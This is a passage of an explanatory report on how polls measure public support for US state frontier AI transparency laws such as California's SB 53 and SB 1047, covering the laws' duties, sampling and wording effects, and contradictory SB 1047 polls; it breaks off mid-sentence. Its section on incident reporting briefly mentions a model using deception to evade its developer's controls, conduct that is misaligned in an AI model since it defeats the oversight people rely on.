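# Public support for frontier AI transparency laws and its weight in state politics

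## What the laws ask of developers and how support for them is measured

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state statutes that require companies training AI models at or near the limit of current capability ("frontier" models) to disclose how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California enacted the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, all three states use the same core template of definitions and thresholds.

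Polls usually find large majorities in favour of frontier AI transparency laws, while technology companies, investors and trade groups have worked to weaken, block or override many of them. It is hard to judge whether public support has affected the outcome, partly because poll questions seldom match what the statutes contain. A pollster may ask in a single sentence about "safety rules for AI companies", while the bill contains several separate duties that legislators can add or remove individually.

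### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later adjustment through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

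Nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, compares four things a law could measure instead: the size of the company, the cost of building the model, the model's results on tests of risky capabilities, and its reach once people use it. Test results and user numbers are closer to the actual risk, but they are available only after training or release, too late to require precautions during training. Developers can estimate how much computing training will take because they have to budget for it. Methods of counting it are fairly well settled, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure. The report nevertheless recommends using computing only as an easy first filter, since the amount used in training reveals little about how a company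 distributes a model or what people do with it.

The revenue threshold, by contrast, is meant to spare small companies. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added one to SB 53 at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. This is in tension with the working group's report, which warned against using ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example.

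Both numbers also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months. The same paper finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the computing that developers report. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing each time the model runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to this kind of computing. California's statute requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

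### Five kinds of duty

These laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The state does not set the safety standard. The Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in July 2025 called the bill a "light-touch approach" under which developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about doing so. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

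Incident reporting rules require a developer to notify a state agency of a critical safety incident within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the state and the urgency. California's definition covers four cases: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. California exempts the reports from its public records law and gives the public an anonymised yearly summary, so a survey respondent who wants AI companies to "disclose accidents" may want more openness than the law provides. Compliance is also uncertain. The working group noted low reporting rates in some mandatory systems elsewhere, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines.

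Whistleblower protections forbid developers from punishing staff who report a danger or a violation. The working group observed in its report that many existing protections cover only reports of law-breaking, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Drafters therefore have to decide whether to protect warnings about danger as well, and whether to cover contractors.

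In an independent audit, an outside party checks what the developer claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes this as a step from transparency to verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. The audits in state law are narrower than those the paper calls for. Illinois, the first state to require annual audits, has auditors check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. Brundage and colleagues also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised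 safety evaluation of frontier AI, and they warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve them without proper scrutiny.

The strictest requirements are liability and approval before release. Liability makes a developer pay when its model causes harm. An approval rule keeps a model off the market until the developer or the state has judged it safe enough. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had elements of both. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. For a first offence that caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

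Of the five duties, only publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents are disclosure in the strict sense, because the developer hands over information and no outsider checks its work or stops a release. Legislators bargain over the duties separately. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text kept incident reporting but left out third-party audits and whistleblower protection. A poll that finds support for a package of all five duties cannot show how many respondents would object if one were dropped.

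### From bill to law

A state bill usually starts in one of two chambers. A committee holds a hearing, may amend the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the full chamber passes it, the second chamber goes through much the same steps, and the first must agree to any changes the second makes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and the legislature needs a supermajority to override a veto.

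SB 53 became law almost nine months after it was introduced. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records its introduction on 7 January 2025, passage by the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and enactment on 29 September. The first Senate vote was 37 to 0. The Assembly then amended the bill, and the California Legislature's analysis lists one set of changes dated 5 September. The Senate accepted the amended text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anyone comparing a poll with a vote therefore has to check which version of the bill each one concerned.

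Lobbyists can intervene at every stage, but some stages are better documented than others. In committee, organisations state their positions publicly. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists two groups as opposed outright, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups as "opposed unless amended", meaning in effect that they would drop their opposition in return for changes. Once both chambers have passed a bill, the bargaining moves to the governor's office, where nobody votes and much of the discussion is private.

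In New York, a bill's text can change after the governor signs it, because the governor can sign on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, the following year. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the technology industry, then signed the original in return for a promise of such changes. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with Hochul having had objections of her own.

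Companies and trade groups that oppose these laws do so in three ways. They lobby legislators and governors for amendments or a veto. They spend money on elections to help candidates who share their views and defeat those who do not, often through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. They also press Congress to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard, and according to the National Law Review it could preempt state laws.

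### Samples and the margin of error

Pollsters question a sample of people to infer what a larger population thinks. In probability sampling, they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. In opt-in sampling, people volunteer, often through advertisements or websites that reward them for taking surveys. Opt-in samples are cheaper, and Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) attributes most of the growth in the number of national pollsters since 2000 to them. They are also less accurate. In a comparison of six online surveys in Pew Research Center's *Signature Reports*, the three opt-in samples had about twice the average error of the three from probability panels.

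No sample matches the population exactly. College graduates and older people, for instance, are more likely to take surveys. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily than others. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of an answer and each non-graduate's as one and a third. In Pew's experience, adjusting for age, race and gender alone is not enough, and its own polls typically adjust for 12 variables.

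A poll is evidence about the population it samples. A survey of all adults indicates what the public wants. A survey of likely voters comes closer to what a politician facing re-election needs to know, but it depends on a guess about who will vote, and roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote even in presidential elections. A national majority is also weak evidence about opinion in a particular state, such as Utah.

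The margin of error expresses the uncertainty that comes from questioning a random sample instead of everyone:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of respondents who give a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the margin so that, over many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. A subgroup of 250 people within the same poll has a margin of 6.2 points, so differences between groups such as Republicans and independents are often much less certain than the result for the full sample.

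Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed, is less certain than either figure alone because both can be off at once. In a poll of 1,000 people with 60% in favour and 30% opposed, net support is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It does not cover errors that arise because the pollster had no chance of reaching some people, or because others declined to take part, misunderstood the question or misreported their views. According to Pew, the real error in a poll estimate averages about twice the stated margin. Opt-in panels are not drawn at random, so their stated margin is at best a rough guide. An error of six points could easily lead to a wrong prediction in a close election, but it would not turn 75% support for a law into a minority. When a question about AI gets a lopsided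 result, its wording is therefore a stronger reason for doubt than the sample size.

### Wording, intensity and salience

A plain question names a policy and asks for an opinion. A balanced question first gives the main arguments of both sides, for instance that published safety plans let outsiders spot dangers and that the paperwork slows American companies down. A push question leads respondents towards one answer, as in "Do you support holding reckless AI companies accountable?" Answers to a plain question show a first reaction, which may not survive an advertising campaign. A balanced question gives some idea of how much support would remain after such a campaign, provided the pollster has presented both sides fairly.

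It matters who paid for a poll because a sponsor can influence which arguments respondents hear and which results reach the press. Election polls can be checked against the result, as in 2022, when many partisan polls predicted a broad Republican victory that did not happen. Polls about a bill usually have no such check, so readers have to rely on the published wording, the sample and the name of the sponsor. A poll published without them deserves little weight.

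Few people have thought about frontier developers before being polled, so it also matters whether they can answer "not sure". Suppose that 55% favour a bill, 15% oppose it and 30% are not sure. Support among those with an opinion is then 79%, but reporting only that accurate figure would hide the fact that nearly a third of respondents had no view. A poll without a "not sure" option pushes these people into a choice they may reverse a week later. Pew finds that opinion on most issues is remarkably stable, but that dramatic events can shift it, especially when people are first learning about a topic.

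Intensity is how strongly people hold a view, and pollsters usually measure it by separating "strongly support" from "somewhat support". Salience is how much the issue matters when people choose a candidate. In its list of what polls can measure, Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) separates where people stand on issues from which issues matter to which voters. A voter may strongly favour audits of AI companies and still choose a governor based entirely on housing costs.

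To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the state, or to rank AI against other issues. Some ask instead whether a candidate's position on AI would change the respondent's vote. The answers to that question are weaker evidence, because people predict their own behaviour poorly and the question has just drawn their attention to AI. A legislator who votes against a large majority on a low-salience issue may lose very few votes, but the companies the bill covers will notice how that legislator voted.

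## What national polls find on disclosure, testing and audits

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that about nine in ten Americans think AI companies should have to publish the results of their safety tests. Its wording is closer to the state laws than the wording of better-known polls. Verasight, a US survey company that sponsored the poll itself, asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 whether regulation should make developers release safety test findings for their most powerful systems. Of these, 55% strongly supported the requirement, another 34% supported it and 11% opposed it. The same share, 89%, wanted independent evaluators to review such systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that was found to pose a risk.

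The published results on disclosure show no respondents without an opinion, since the four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" add up to 100%. Verasight did offer a no-opinion option when it asked whether respondents trusted the US government or the developer Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which gives fuller results of the same poll, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. At least 38% of respondents must therefore have supported publication without having heard of Claude, one of the main products it would cover.

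The state laws also impose duties that Verasight did not mention, such as reporting critical safety incidents and publishing a safety framework, which a developer can write before it has any test results. Verasight's question also included no opposing argument, such as the risk that detailed test results could help attackers. It measures people's first reaction to openness but gives little idea of their views on the details that legislators and lobbyists negotiate.

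Reports on three other large national polls give no figure for public support for requiring developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Fox News (2026) asked which goal AI regulation should put first. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is mainly about testing and review. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, covers AI that decides on loans, insurance claims and hiring.

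### Safety, testing and regulation in general

The Fox News poll had the most dependable sample of the three. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by telephone. Eighty percent said regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest, and 19% chose promoting innovation. Answers hardly differed by party, but 66% of voters under 30 chose the public interest, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

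It is hard to infer a view on any bill from this result. Legislators could agree that the public comes first and still disagree about how much a disclosure law would slow innovation, which Fox News did not ask about.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research and polling group that works on advanced AI, asked questions that were closer to actual policy choices. Most had respondents choose between two approaches, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Respondents preferred a formal government review of advanced AI, like the one for new drugs, to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. Support for oversight was highest, at 78%, when the alternative was no regulation, and lowest, at 59%, when AIPI asked about national-security testing by the federal government. Mandatory safety testing before release got 71%, and required review beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The proposals differ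 in substance as well as wording, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the 19-point range, but a pollster could still choose any of these results as the headline number.

AIPI surveyed 1,007 people from opt-in panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. The difference is probably due to weighting, which makes a sample less informative when some answers count much more than others. A random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin.

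A drug cannot go on sale until a regulator approves it, and none of the state laws gives a regulator that power over AI models. Most people who want drug-style review would probably also accept disclosure, which demands less of companies, but some may regard a published safety plan as a substitute for real control and oppose it for that reason. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the 20% who preferred a light touch would accept disclosure.

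Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Republican voters a similar question. Among them, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. That question is worded fairly neutrally, but other parts of the questionnaire are less so. One item made respondents choose between two officials' remarks, "We've got to let the private sector cook" and "We're going to make sure that things stay safe", and few people who have not followed the debate would pick the first.

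Some pollsters asked only whether there should be more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey questioned 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026. Gallup also found that Americans prefer to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows.

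People can want more regulation for reasons that have nothing to do with frontier models. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten respondents expected AI to cut jobs. Safety frameworks and incident reports would not prevent job losses. A legislator who cites Annenberg's 65% in support of a frontier transparency law assumes that the law addresses what those respondents had in mind.

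The main national results from 2026 are these:

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | What respondents favoured | For | Against | Republicans / Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults, mixed recruitment | Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% | – |
| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, random | Protecting the public over promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 77% / 83% |
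| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Drug-style review over a light touch | 68% | 20% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 66% / 64% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 11–26 February | About 2,000 adults, opt-in | Government test for new AI that makes important decisions | 78% | 22% | 78% / 82% |
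| Program for Public Consultation | 11–26 February | About 2,000 adults, opt-in | Government audits of such AI already in use | 74% | 25% | 73% / 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults, random | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | – | Majorities of both |

Where the table gives figures for both parties, they differ by six points or less. The gap was larger in a telephone poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in October. Nearly seven in ten thought the US government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, including 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. The poll covered only one state, and its question asked voters to choose between government and business, a choice that often divides the parties. Questions about "testing" or "safety" may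 hide some of that disagreement.

### The Maryland surveys: answers after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation specialises in surveys that inform people before asking for their verdict. In July and August 2025 it put 1,202 adults from opt-in panels through a questionnaire of about 20 minutes, which it published as Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main proposal concerned the testing of AI programs that make important decisions about people:

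1. Respondents read a briefing on what AI can do, the benefits people expect from it, and the harm it has caused or might cause.
2. They read the proposal. The government or an approved outside body would test new programs for use in areas such as lending, hiring and health insurance, and a program that failed could not go into general use.
3. They read ten arguments, alternately for and against, and rated how convincing each one was.
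4. They read the proposal again and rated it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), with 5 meaning "just tolerable".
5. They said whether they favoured or opposed it.

According to the university's press release, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text to make sure it used the strongest arguments. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument at least somewhat convincing. The most effective was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument at least somewhat convincing, which means many people must have seen merit in both sides.

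In the end 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. But only 70% of respondents rated it above 5 out of 10, so at least 9% favoured it while finding it just tolerable at best.

This is good evidence that most people will still back testing minutes after reading serious objections to it. It does not show how many changed their minds, because the researchers did not ask for people's views before presenting the arguments. Their national survey of February 2026 allows a rough comparison, since it asked shorter questions on the same two subjects without any arguments. In that survey, 78% favoured tests and 74% favoured audits, compared with 79% and 78% after the arguments in 2025. If the arguments had put many people off on balance, support should have been clearly lower in 2025. But the surveys also differed in wording and date, and a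 proper test would split a single sample at random and show the arguments to only half of it.

The Maryland respondents read equal numbers of arguments from each side, with a supporting argument always first. In a real campaign against a bill, voters in a state where the industry is advertising may hear one side many times and the other hardly at all.

In the 2025 survey, 74% would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained an AI program, including a summary of the data and how they obtained it. Respondents had first rated two arguments for the rule and two against it. Among the arguments against, 59% found it convincing that the government might leak the information and compromise intellectual property, and 66% found it convincing that officials should have to go to a judge first. This is the only one of these results in which people endorsed a disclosure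 rule after reading the case against it. However, the rule differs from those in the state laws because the information would go to the government and concern training data.

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts for its 2026 series. Its Iowa questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave respondents a one-sentence description of each proposal and no arguments for or against. The survey therefore shows how widespread support is, but not whether it withstands opposing arguments. Across the states and districts, 71% to 85% favoured tests and 58% to 77% favoured audits. The margin of error was as high as 7.6 points in some places, so opinion on audits could be fairly evenly split where support was lowest.

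### A choice between designs

In an ordinary poll, people can support every safeguard on the list. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents had to choose between proposals whose features varied at random. The survey firm Dynata questioned 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

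The eight possible proposals differed in three features: their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For each pair, respondents picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features varied at random, safety and innovation proposals were on average the same in every other respect, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must have been the reason.

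Respondents did choose them more often, by 12 percentage points. They also favored government over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

Twelve points looks tiny beside the 61-point lead for protecting the public in the Fox News poll, but the two numbers measure different things. The two proposals in a pair could share a feature as long as they were not identical, and in 3 out of 7 pairs they had the same purpose. In those pairs purpose could not influence the choice, and safety proposals necessarily won half the time. A 12-point gap overall means that people chose about 56% of all safety proposals. If x is the share they chose when the other proposal was about innovation, then

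(3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × x) = 56%

and x is about 60%. So when people had to choose between safety and innovation, and had two other features to consider as well, safety won about three times in five. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the four to one that Fox News found. Part of the difference comes from the range of countries. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not statistically significant in China.

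American respondents also preferred government authorities to technology firms, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology made no difference across the seven countries, which fits the small party gaps in most of the US polls. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary disclosure, audits or incident reporting, so their experiment cannot show which kind of transparency law people would prefer. Their result on who should develop the rules is still relevant, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois require a safety framework but let the developer write it. An American who prefers government rules to industry rules might consider that too lenient. To find out, researchers would have to run a similar experiment that varied the features legislators negotiate,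 such as yearly audits, reporting deadlines and the size of fines.

### Do people mean it?

Sceptics can argue that figures like 80% or 89% are weak evidence of real support, because people without settled views will agree to anything that sounds safe. Agreeing has no consequences for a respondent, and hardly anyone opposes safety itself. If so, much of the apparent majority would disappear once voters heard about costs or lost interest.

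Some of AIPI's results fit this objection. The highest figures in its survey, 82% to 86%, came from three statements that respondents could agree or disagree with, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Its three questions asking whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal found 59% to 71% support. The off switch may be a more popular idea, but agree-or-disagree questions are also the easiest to answer yes to without thinking.

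Preferences in the survey also depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safety rules. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. AIPI concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than calling for a ban, which seems right. This is a reason to be wary of any poll that offers a single proposal and no alternative.

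Polls find considerably lower support for regulating AI when they offer a middle option. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025 in which 58% agreed that government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who took a side, 77% were in favour, close to the support found in polls without a middle option. Quite a few supporters in those polls may therefore have preferred to answer "neither".

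Support for regulation is lower among the least informed, which counts against the objection that it comes mainly from people who have not thought about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to want regulation. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 93% of those with a postgraduate degree favoured testing, compared with 75% of those with no more than a high school education. Independents were the least likely to have read or heard much about AI, and also the least likely to support the proposal. Education and party are correlated with many other attitudes, so these results do not prove that knowledge produces support.

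Answers about regulation also fit with people's other beliefs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 US survey that perceived risk and trust in government predicted support for slowing or banning AI development, while people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. Thoughtless agreement would not produce this pattern. Support for the Maryland proposals also barely changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 81% to 79% for testing and from 77% to 78% for audits. This is weaker evidence, because individual changes of opinion can cancel out in the total.

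Forced-choice questions also help, because respondents cannot agree with both options. Oversight won in all of AIPI's forced-choice questions, and safety won in the conjoint experiment. The public does seem to prefer more oversight to less, but much less strongly than the largest numbers suggest. Most people probably have no view on whether a transparency law should include an audit.

### State or federal responsibility

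Americans care more about having some AI rules than about which level of government sets them. AIPI asked respondents which of three arrangements came closest to their views. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules regardless, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, and 14% were not sure. Only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats favoured barring the states.

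AIPI adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and third groups is equally valid and shows that 66% would accept federal rules in place of state ones once Congress has acted. The half of voters in the middle object to taking power from the states while there is no federal law, but their answer does not indicate how strong a federal law they would want in return. Polls on specific preemption proposals are better discussed with the federal effort to override state laws.

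Fox News instead asked how much responsibility different institutions should have. Of those polled, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. Respondents rated each institution separately, so many presumably want shared responsibility. State governments still came last, although states have passed the frontier transparency laws.

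People may also want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the federal government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The survey dates from February 2026, under a Republican president, and people tend to trust government less when the other party runs it. Some Democrats may prefer state rules for the same reason, whatever they think of federal regulation in principle.

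### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

In May 2026, 77% of voters in the Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That month, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gave people in competitive congressional districts a list of issues that included AI. AI got 1%, compared with 15% for government corruption and 7% for government spending and debt.

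The two results are compatible because Fox News asked about AI on its own, whereas Navigator had voters weigh it against their other concerns, as they do in an election.

AI did no better in September, when it came last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold (2026) reported for the news site Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. Half of the voters nevertheless thought that AI was moving too fast, and voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in New York and became a leading target of the AI industry when he ran unsuccessfully for Congress. The organisation would have welcomed a high ranking for AI, so there is little reason to suspect that it pushed the result down.

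Such lists may still understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might choose the economy, and someone angry about a new data centre might choose energy prices or the environment. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's poll, 61% of likely voters in Georgia opposed building more data centres for AI, mainly for local reasons such as water and electricity use and the quality of life nearby. A candidate could win votes on that issue without mentioning safety frameworks.

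Concern could also grow. In AIPI's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June 2026. But people can expect AI to matter more in politics generally without planning to change their own vote. Exit polls, which survey people who have just voted, are a better guide to what influenced their votes.

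## California's SB 1047: contradictory polls and a veto

Pollsters rarely ask about a frontier AI bill by name, but by September 2024 at least eight polls had measured support for California's SB 1047. The statewide results ranged from 28% to 77%. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What the bill would have required

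Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these for more than $10 million. Its aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had duties at three stages:

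1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol, from which it could remove trade secrets and dangerous details.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards.
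3. For as long as it kept the model in use, it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, submit a signed statement of compliance every year and, from 2026, pay for a yearly independent audit.

SB 1047 was stricter than a disclosure law. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similar models, so a company that wrote a weak protocol could have broken the law even if it followed that protocol. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, left out these requirements when summing up the safeguards as mostly having a policy, publishing it and following it.

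The attorney general could sue for penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order requiring a developer to comply.

SB 1047 proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models as part of state oversight. A state agency would write regulations, such as updates to the computing threshold, and the board would have to approve them. Developers would not need approval from the board or the attorney general before releasing a model.

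### The polls side by side

The earliest poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), dates from May. According to an August 2024 article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in The American Prospect, it was commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The lobbying arm was one of the bill's three official co-sponsors. AIPI, which supports AI regulation, ran statewide polls in July and August. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) is the July poll, and its *Poll* is a press release on the August one.

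The bill's opponents had one poll, conducted by the firm Bold Decision and released by the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) presents the poll with its complete questionnaire.

In September AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. Critics had objected to earlier polls on the bill, and the two wanted wording both sides could accept. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

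| Sponsor | Dates (2024) | Sample | What respondents heard first | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (David Binder Research) | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, telephone and online | Safety tests and safeguards; no opposing argument | 77% | Not published | – |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | +39 |
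| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, online | Safety tests and liability | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| California Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | A new agency, fines and lost jobs; no supporting argument | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, online | Safety protocols, audits and a state board; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | +37 |

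The other polls add little. AIPI found 70% support in a third statewide poll at the end of August, according to The American Prospect. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign, but most of them could not vote in California. The same press release cites a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of the state's Latino voters supported the bill. It gives no opposition figure for either poll.

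AIPI's polls found 59% support in July and 65% a month later, a difference within the margin of error of about seven points for comparing the two polls. Net support rose by only one point, so people who had been unsure seem to have divided roughly evenly between the sides.

### Why chance cannot explain the gap

The joint poll found 62% support and the Chamber's poll 28%, a difference of 34 points. The stated margins of error are 3.5 points for the joint poll and 3.1 for the Chamber's. For a difference between two separate samples, the margins combine like this:

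margin for the difference = √(3.5² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.7 points

The gap is about seven times the margin of error. Doubling that margin to 9.4 points, to allow for errors other than chance, still leaves about 25 points unexplained.

Opinion had hardly any time to change between the polls. AIPI's August poll, which found 65% support, closed four days before the Chamber's began. To explain the difference, support would have had to fall by more than half in less than a week and then recover within about a month. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, between the Chamber's poll and the joint one, but AIPI had found similar support for the earlier version.

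The answer options differed too. The Chamber offered "neutral" as a choice, and 26% took it, whereas only 13% in the joint poll took neither side. Even if every neutral respondent had really been a supporter, the Chamber's figure would have been 54%, eight points short of the joint poll's. Most of the gap must come from what the pollsters told people before asking for their opinion:

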